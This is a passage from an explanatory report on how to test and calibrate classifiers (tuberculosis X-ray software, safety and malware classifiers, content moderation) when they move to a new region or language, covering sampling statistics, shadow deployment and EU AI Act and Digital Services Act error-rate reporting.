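Few programmes have the time for a full study. The Stop TB Partnership lists three simpler ways to set a threshold. A programme can take a threshold from earlier experience or published research and keep it ("set and forget"), change it when problems appear, or adjust it repeatedly until the results are acceptable.

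*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by Médecins Sans Frontières in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Before introducing the CAD4TB software, the team ran it on X-rays from the previous months. Radiologists had referred 35% of the people in those X-rays for a sputum test, and at a threshold of 25 the software would have referred the same share. In its first two weeks of use, the software referred 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28 and, eight months later, to 32. After that, referrals fell from 32.6% to less than 25% of the people screened, and the share of people found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%.

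This method is quick and keeps the number of tests within what the laboratory can handle. But the radiologists and the software could each refer 35% of people and still choose different ones. The team also found fewer cases after the last change. The higher threshold may have missed some, or fewer of the later visitors may have been ill. People with low scores and no symptoms did not take the test, so the data are not enough to tell why.

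### How many items to label

No lab test can confirm whether a safety classifier is right, so the closest substitute is the judgement of people who know the language and the place. They should label real items from the new market, because translated test sets have their own errors.

Suppose they label n randomly chosen harmful items and the classifier catches every one. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

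(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the formula comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 harmful items and no misses, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. The same formula applies to false positives. To show with the same confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, the company has to run the classifier on 3,000 harmless items without any being flagged.

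Most classifiers will make some errors, and the limit then rises.

| Misses among the harmful items | Upper limit on the miss rate | Upper limit with 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.6% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 5.7% |

The calculation assumes that the items are independent. Testing on 300 variants of one banking trojan, or 300 slightly altered copies of one threat, reveals little more than testing on one. The sample should therefore cover many senders and several weeks.

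Finding the harmful messages is the expensive part of testing. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a random sample needs about 60,000 messages to include 300 harmful ones. At the rate GovTech paid its annotators, 0.20 Singapore dollars per text, labelling each message once would cost 12,000 Singapore dollars per language. A large company can afford this for its main markets, but probably not for every dialect.

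With so few harmful messages, the annotators' mistakes can also distort the measured detection rate. Suppose they recognise all 300 harmful messages but wrongly label 1% of the 59,700 harmless ones as harmful. Then 597 of the 897 messages labelled harmful, or two-thirds, are actually harmless. A classifier that flags 285 of the 300 harmful messages and none of the 597 harmless ones would seem to have a detection rate of 285/897, or 32%, when its true rate is 95%. A second round of labelling would correct most of this error, and it only has to cover the 897 messages.

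### Sampling more where harm is likely

A company can label fewer items if it divides them into groups, or strata, and labels a larger share of the items in groups that probably contain more harm. An obvious way to divide them is by the classifier's score. In the following invented example, a new market produces a million messages, and 5,000 of them are harmful.

| Score | Messages | Harmful | Labelled | Harmful ones found | Messages each label stands for |
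|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 20,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Just below it | 50,000 | 900 | 2,000 | 36 | 25 |
| Low | 930,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 0 | 310 |

The company multiplies the number of harmful messages it finds in each group by the figure in the last column and adds the results, which gives 200 × 20 + 36 × 25 + 0 × 310 = 4,900 harmful messages. The classifier flagged 4,000 of them, so its estimated detection rate is 4,000/4,900, or 82%. The true rate is 80%. A random sample of 6,000 messages would have contained only about 30 harmful ones, so an estimate based on it could easily have been off by 14 points.

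Without the multiplication, the company would divide the 200 flagged messages by all 236 harmful ones it had found and get 85%. This would be too high, because the company checked a larger share of the messages that the classifier rated as more likely to be harmful.

Labelling the low-scoring group is worthwhile, even though 3,000 labels there turned up no harmful messages. If the group contained 3,000 harmful messages instead of 100, perhaps in a dialect the classifier was not trained on, the true detection rate would be 4,000/7,900, or 51%. A company that had labelled only the other two groups would still estimate 82%. With 3,000 labels in the low-scoring group, it would find about ten harmful messages, each representing 310, and notice the problem.

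Finding no harmful messages in the sample is only moderately reassuring, because by the rule above the group could still contain up to 930,000 × 3/3,000 = 930 of them. With 930, the detection rate would be 69%. Stratified sampling saves the most labels when low scores reliably mean harmless messages, and the company does not yet know whether they do in a new language.

Other sources of harmful items cause a similar bias. A list of banned words finds messages with those words, and user reports find messages that upset somebody enough to report them. Both are useful for collecting examples, but if all the harmful test items come from a word list, the detection rate applies only to harm that people express in the listed words. Codlin and colleagues had the same problem with their X-rays. The screening programme had tested the sputum of only about a tenth of the people it X-rayed, mostly those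 whose X-rays looked abnormal to a radiologist, so they warn against using their data to choose a threshold for a programme.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

A company without any local labels can still count how many items its classifier flags. If q is the share flagged, rearranging the formula for Meta's flagged posts gives the prevalence π in terms of the detection rate d and the false positive rate f:

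π = (q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the classifier had a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% in its home market, and it flags 5% of messages in the new market. The formula gives a prevalence of (5 − 2)/(95 − 2), or 3.2%.

This is correct under pure label shift, which leaves both error rates unchanged. But if the detection rate has fallen to 60% in the new market, the prevalence is (5 − 2)/(60 − 2), or 5.2%.

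| Per 100,000 messages | Detection rate still 95% | Detection rate down to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 3,226 | 5,172 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 3,065 | 3,103 |
| Harmful messages missed | 161 | 2,069 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1,935 | 1,897 |
| All messages flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The classifier misses about thirteen times as many harmful messages in the second case, but the flag rate is the same. A market with no harmful messages would also have the same flag rate if the false positive rate there had risen to 5%.

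The company therefore needs some local labels, and it matters which items it labels. Many companies already have reviewers who check flagged messages. In the example, these reviewers would find that 61% of the flags are correct in the first case and 62% in the second, but they would not learn how many harmful messages the classifier misses. The two cases differ in the 95,000 messages that the classifier did not flag. A random sample of 500 of these would contain about one harmful message in the first case and eleven in the second. A few days of reading would be enough to distinguish a classifier that works from one that misses 40% of harmful messages.

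### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers give a confidence with each prediction, and a company can average it over the new market's items to estimate accuracy there. This estimate is often too high because classifiers tend to be too confident about unfamiliar inputs.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict a classifier's accuracy on new data using labels from the source only. Suppose a company's classifier is right on 90% of held-out source items. The company finds the confidence level that 90% of those items exceed, say 0.7. If 82% of items in the new market exceed 0.7, the predicted accuracy there is 82%. In the paper's tests, mostly on images, the predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

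Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. If the same messages have different correct labels in two markets, the classifier's inputs and confidences are identical in both, but its accuracy differs. Later methods, such as *STAMP*, have the same limit.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for rare harms, because a classifier that flags nothing would still be right about most content. Even a perfect prediction of accuracy would not reveal that failure. Classifiers can also be confident when they are wrong. An early version of HaloGuard was almost certain that a Chinese remark about nice weather was harmful. A fall in confidence is a good reason to look more closely, but steady confidence is only weak evidence that a classifier works in the new market.

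### Correcting for a biased sample without labels

Thirumuruganathan, Deniz and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Sampling Bias in Cybersecurity with Unlabeled Data*, use unlabelled files from the target both to detect a shift and to retrain the classifier. In one test for a shift, they mix equal numbers of source and target files and train a second classifier to tell them apart. The two sets differ if this classifier does well, and are practically indistinguishable if it does no better than chance.

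This test is nearly useless on raw text when the language changes. Any program can tell Thai from English by the script, whether or not the guard model works in Thai. A score no better than chance can also mislead, because it does not rule out concept shift.

The second test measures how far each target file is from the source files most similar to it, and compares this with the usual distance between source files. If the target files are typically much farther away, the source probably lacks files like them. Finding out whether the classifier gets those files wrong still requires labels.

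To retrain the classifier, Thirumuruganathan and colleagues give the target files provisional labels and add the most confidently labelled ones to the training data. They have two ways of producing these labels. In one, the computer learns a representation in which files with the same label lie close together, and each target file gets the label of the class whose average is nearer. The other works in a loop:

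1. Train a classifier on the source files and use it to label the target files.
2. Train a second classifier on the target files with these provisional labels.
3. Use the second classifier to label the source files.
4. Compare the result with the correct source labels, adjust the shared representation to reduce the errors, and start again.

A classifier trained on EMBER, a collection of Windows files from 2018, had an F1 of only 72.5% on another collection, UCSB-Packed. About 68% of the files in UCSB-Packed are malicious, so if the test had the same proportion, labeling every file malicious would have given an F1 of 81%. The first method raised F1 to 91.6% and the loop raised it to 93.8%, not far from the 98.6% of a classifier trained on UCSB-Packed itself. On Android apps from AndroZoo, F1 rose from 83% to 93.7%.

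Other attempts to adapt a classifier without target labels went worse. All eight methods that Kalluri and colleagues tried on photographs lowered accuracy, and CORAL helped some Android detectors but harmed others. The methods here assume that the unlabelled files resemble those the classifier will be used on, that both sets come from about the same period, and that similar files mostly have the same label.

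The last assumption fails when a new kind of malware looks like harmless software. Suppose a trojan in the target market resembles an ordinary banking program. The first classifier labels it harmless, and the second classifier learns to do the same. The second classifier then labels the source files without mistakes, because the source contains no such trojan. The loop seems to have worked perfectly, even though the retrained classifier now labels the trojan harmless with even higher confidence.

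Thirumuruganathan and colleagues could measure their gains because both collections had labels. A company with only unlabelled files would not know whether retraining had helped or harmed the classifier. The researchers estimate that an expert has to label hundreds of items to get a good idea of a classifier's performance. Unlabelled data can reduce the number of local labels needed for training, but not the number needed for testing.

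### Running the classifier without acting on its output

Before launch, a company can run the classifier on real traffic in the new market and store the scores without blocking, hiding or reporting anything. Engineers call this a shadow deployment. The team in Manila did something similar when it ran CAD4TB on old X-rays before using the software to decide who would be tested.

A trial like this provides the unlabelled local data and the scores for dividing messages into groups. It also quickly shows the most common false positives, such as a widely used tax program, so the company can correct the model before any customer loses a file.

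The company should decide beforehand what result would be good enough, for instance a detection rate of at least 90% and a false positive rate below 0.1%. It can then label a stratified sample and check whether any threshold meets both conditions. If none does, the company needs more local training data, or it can limit the classifier to sending items to human reviewers. When it launches the classifier, it can start by acting only on the highest scores and lower the threshold as it collects more labels.

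During a shadow deployment, harmful items still get through unless an older filter stays in place. Annotators have to read what people wrote, which may require consent or a legal basis. People who want to evade a classifier have no reason to change their behaviour until it starts blocking them. A trial in a quiet month also gives little evidence of how the classifier will perform in a crisis. In May 2021, Meta's caseload in Arabic and Hebrew rose as much as tenfold on peak days.

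After launch, the company should keep labelling a small random sample of unflagged items, because complaints, appeals and reviewers' work tend to draw attention only to flagged ones. In the example with the 5% flag rate, labelling 500 unflagged items a month would have exposed the fall in detection from 95% to 60%.

Each new version of the classifier needs a trial too. Codlin and colleagues think tuberculosis programmes are unlikely to run two versions side by side. For a company that screens messages on its own servers, doing so mostly takes computing time. The company can run the new version on the same messages as the old one without acting on its results, label a sample of the messages on which the two disagree, and set a new threshold before switching.

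## European rules on local data and on error rates by language

Most companies can choose whether to test a classifier in a new market, but two European Union laws limit that choice. The AI Act requires providers of some AI systems to use data that reflect the setting where people will use the system, but it does not cover most of the classifiers described so far. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. It does cover the kind of classifier described so far, but the reported figures depend so much on what a platform counts as an error that a poor classifier can score better than a good one.

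### Local data under the AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems. Its fourth paragraph, in the current text of the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and test data to take into account what is "particular to the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system is meant to be used. Moving a system from the United States to Brazil changes the geographical setting, and moving it from a sandbox to customers' computers changes the functional one. The paragraph doesn't mention language, but a change of language would presumably count as a change of context.

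Providers have considerable discretion because the duty goes only as far as the system's intended purpose requires, and they define that purpose. A company with no Greek data could declare that its product is not for use in Greece, which would at least warn Greek customers. The rules also set no minimum amount of local data. Article 10(3) allows several datasets to meet the standard in combination, so a company could probably add local examples to a foreign collection instead of replacing it. In the experiment with Windows malware, even a small share of foreign files helped the American detector a great deal.

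Under Article 42(1), authorities presume that a system meets Article 10(4) if the provider has trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting of its intended use. The presumption depends on which data the provider used, not on how well the system performs. HaloGuard, for instance, had Hindi training data but still flagged most harmless Hindi prompts. Another article of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it gives no figure.

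### Which classifiers count as high-risk

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems in certain fields. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, mentions biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The second is systems embedded in products that EU safety law already covers.

The listed fields do not include malware detection, content moderation or screening a chatbot's messages. The Act does list safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, but its preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. So an antivirus company can train a detector entirely on American files and sell it in Poland without breaking Article 10.

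A guard model could still come under the duty as part of a larger system. If a migration authority used a chatbot to help assess asylum claims, the chatbot would probably be high-risk, and its provider would presumably have to account for the guard's data too. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is probably in the second group, as a medical device, so the legal duty would apply to the one kind of classifier that is already normally tested locally.

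These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, also lists an August 2030 deadline for systems already on the market that are meant for public authorities.

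### The reporting template

The Digital Services Act, already in force, requires online services to report on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" (Article 15(1)(e)). Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must give these indicators for each of the 24 official languages (Article 42(2)(c)).

The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the law also leaves open which data a platform should test on and who decides the correct answer. For the first few years, each platform reported in its own way.

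A common template now applies, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Very large platforms publish a spreadsheet every six months, and the first ones, for July to December 2025, came out in February 2026. For each language, a platform enters:

- how many measures software took entirely by itself, and how many it did not
- the accuracy, precision and recall (detection rate) of the automated measures, as numbers between 0 and 1

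Each classifier should have its own rows, and the platform has to explain its choice of indicators. It describes its method in a separate document, where it can add other measures, such as the false positive rate, and should describe "where possible" how errors vary between groups of users. A platform could use this description to report on errors in Arabic or in a dialect, but it doesn't have to.

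An item in several languages counts towards the one in which the violation occurs. If only the English subtitles of a German video break the rules, the video counts as English. If the violation is only in the images, the item counts towards no language. The figures by language therefore leave out the kind of regional difference that affected the photographs of stoves and bridegrooms.

The template has a more basic flaw. According to the European Commission, the three indicators describe "automatically removed content". Suppose a platform takes this literally and checks a sample of removed posts. Every post in the sample was flagged, so

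accuracy = correct removals / all removals = precision

recall = correct removals / correct removals = 100%

The first two figures are then equal, and the third, recall, is 100% for every classifier in every language. To calculate the actual recall, the platform also needs to look for violations among the posts its software left up. Readers therefore can't interpret a recall figure unless the platform explains which posts it sampled.

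### What platforms count as an error

The accuracy figures that platforms publicise are mostly overall figures, and they measure different things.

TikTok reported an accuracy of 99.1% for its automated moderation of videos and advertisements in 2024, according to Euronews (2024). The figure for July to December 2025 was 97.6%, which the trade publication Global Dating Insights describes as the share of automated decisions that later checks confirmed. The implied error rate rose from 0.9% to 2.4%, but the newer report also covers comments for the first time, so the classifiers may not have become worse at moderating videos and advertisements. Neither figure accounts for violations that TikTok's software missed.

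Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that it removed less than 1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram worldwide, and that it removed less than 0.1% by mistake. If the true figures were close to these limits, about one removal in ten was a mistake. The 0.1% figure sounds small because it is a share of all content, nearly all of which is harmless and was never likely to be removed. Meta also reports precision, the share of removals that were correct, which is more informative.

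X says it lets some models act without human review based on their historical accuracy. This is sensible, but it affects comparisons between languages. Suppose a platform automates removals in a language only once its classifier reaches 95% precision there. Precision will then be about 95% in every language with automation, including those the classifier handles badly, where it will remove fewer posts.

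Platforms have often counted a decision as an error when they reversed it after an appeal. This takes no extra work, because they have to handle appeals anyway, but it makes the error rate depend on how many users appeal. The share of users who appeal varies enormously between platforms. The table uses figures from Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a study of eight platforms' reports by a unit of the Danish digital ministry. The last column is calculated from the other two.

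| Per million EU users per month | Moderation decisions | Complaints | Complaints per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 293,050 | 14,093 | 4.8 |
| LinkedIn | 11,835 | 446 | 3.8 |
| YouTube | 10,186 | 139 | 1.4 |
| Pinterest | 355,156 | 653 | 0.2 |

(The match is rough, since the decisions include only those that platforms took on their own initiative, and some complaints may concern other decisions.)

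*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the DSA's first two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. If each platform in the table reversed 30% of complaints, the error rate by this method would be 1.4% for TikTok and 0.06% for Pinterest. That difference would come entirely from how often users complain, not from the accuracy of either platform's classifiers. Pinterest often restricts a post's visibility instead of removing it, and perhaps its users don't notice or don't mind.

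### A worse classifier with a lower error rate

Languages can differ in the same way within one platform. In this invented example, each of two languages has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. Users of the smaller language appeal less often, perhaps because the appeal form is only in English. Reviewers also know that language less well and uphold more of the wrong removals. No appeal against a correct removal succeeds.

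| | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Removed correctly | 900 | 300 |
| Removed wrongly | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong removals that users appeal | 50 | 20 |
| Reversed on appeal | 45 | 10 |
| **Reported error rate** | 45 of 1,000, or 4.5% | 10 of 500, or 2.0% |
| True precision | 90% | 60% |
| True recall | 90% | 30% |

The classifier in the small language wrongly removes twice as many posts and misses seven times as many violations, but the platform truthfully reports an error rate less than half as high for it. If the platform hired better reviewers for the small language, they would reverse more removals and the reported error rate would rise.

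If independent speakers of the language checked a sample of the removals, they would find the true precision of 60%, regardless of who appeals, but this check would not detect the 700 missed violations.

### Who can check decisions in Latvian

Checking a sample requires people who know the language. The same spreadsheets show how many moderators each platform has, and the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati compiled these figures for July to December 2025.

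| Platform | Official EU languages with moderators | Danish-speaking moderators |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 23 of 24 | 25, shared |
| YouTube | 23 of 24 | 24 |
| TikTok | 22 of 24 | 11 |
| X | 9 of 24 | 0 |

Platforms can have very few moderators for some languages. Facebook and Instagram together had 2,961 moderators who spoke Spanish, but only three who spoke Estonian, two who spoke Latvian and one who spoke Maltese. If X reports an error rate for Danish, it is unclear who decided which removals were errors. X could have used translations or another model, and either could repeat the classifier's mistakes.

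Moderators can count as speakers of a language without being fluent. The minimum is B2, the fourth of six levels on the European scale for language learners. Someone at that level can follow most ordinary text but might well miss a new slur or an ironic remark. In its 2024 report, quoted by Euronews, TikTok wrote that some problems are "highly localised in terms of language and region".

Small languages also produce small samples. If a reviewer finds no mistakes among 60 automated removals in Maltese, the platform can report a precision of 100%. By the rule for zero errors in the previous section, the true share of mistakes could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%. The required spreadsheet has no column for a margin of error, although a platform can mention the sample size in its notes.

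### What reviewers and the Commission make of the reports

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) says that the new format lets people easily compare how many decisions platforms make about subjects such as cyber violence or scams. The Commission also expects researchers to check the reports against a public database in which platforms record individual decisions. Those checks could expose missing or misclassified decisions, but not missed violations, because a platform makes no entry for a post it never noticed.

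The Danish reviewers are less satisfied. They call the template a step in the right direction, but they found many empty fields in some reports and incorrect figures in others. Some platforms reported only violations of their own rules and left out illegal content. The reviewers concentrated on moderators, moderation decisions, complaints and user reports, not on error rates by language. They also found that Snapchat had been receiving about 50,000 reports a month about the sexual exploitation and abuse of minors, but that the figure fell to about 100 under the new template because Snapchat had changed how it counts. Similar changes could distort comparisons of error rates over time.

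Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which predates the template, says that Meta could not always separate Facebook's data from those of its other services.

The DSA requires an independent audit every year, which should make the figures more reliable. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the law's most significant innovations, because critics have long regarded platforms' transparency reports as public relations that nobody could verify. The consultancy KPMG (2026) compared the audits and found that results are steadily improving but that transparency reporting remains difficult. An auditor can confirm that a platform calculated its error rate as described, but this doesn't help much if the description leaves out harmful content the platform missed.

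Some evidence about missed harm comes from outside the platforms' reports. The Danish study cites a European project in which experts found 1,130 cases of illegal hate speech on Facebook, X and TikTok between January 2023 and June 2024 and reported them to the platforms. The platforms removed 247, or 22%. The experts could find only posts that were still online, so this rate measures how platforms respond to reports, not what share of hate speech their classifiers miss.

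Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about both posts that platforms removed and posts they left up. According to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*, the centre reviewed decisions to leave hate speech up and overturned 70% of them. People choose which cases to bring, so the 70% is not a miss rate either. But it does suggest that a platform with a low rate of wrong removals can still miss a lot of hate speech.

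Meta's recent changes make that combination more likely. The company announced in early 2025 that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, and it now uses automated systems in a more targeted way. The Danish study cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. If the remaining removals are the clearest cases, precision will rise. But precision doesn't measure whether Meta now misses more hate speech in Danish than in German.

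### Reading the figures for signs of regional shift

Comparing languages is most useful when the platform, classifier and definition of error are the same. If such a comparison shows clearly lower precision for Estonian than for German in several reports in a row, someone should investigate.

A classifier that works as well in Estonian as in other languages may still have lower precision there if violations are rarer or the platform uses a lower threshold. Outsiders would need the prevalence of violations and the threshold for each language to distinguish these causes from a classifier that handles Estonian badly, and the template requires neither.

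Equal error rates across languages don't prove that a classifier works equally well in each, because platforms may automate only the easy decisions in a difficult language. The number of automated measures per language might reveal this, but as the Danish reviewers complain, platforms don't report how much content people post. If software removed 10,000 German posts and 100 Estonian ones, nobody outside the platform could tell how much of the difference came from the classifier.

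Official languages also match regions only roughly. German covers both Germany and Austria. The reports don't show which country's Portuguese a classifier learned from, so one trained on Brazilian posts could do badly on posts from Portugal without any sign of it in the reports. The reports also don't have to include rows for Arabic or Turkish, which many people in the EU speak.

Recall would be the best of the three indicators for detecting a regional shift, since it doesn't depend on prevalence as long as violations look the same. But it is also the easiest for a platform to get wrong or make meaningless. The DSA offers another way to measure recall. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, researchers can apply for access to a platform's internal data to study risks in the EU. A team with random samples of Danish and Estonian posts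 and the classifier's scores for them could independently measure how much harm the classifier misses in each language.
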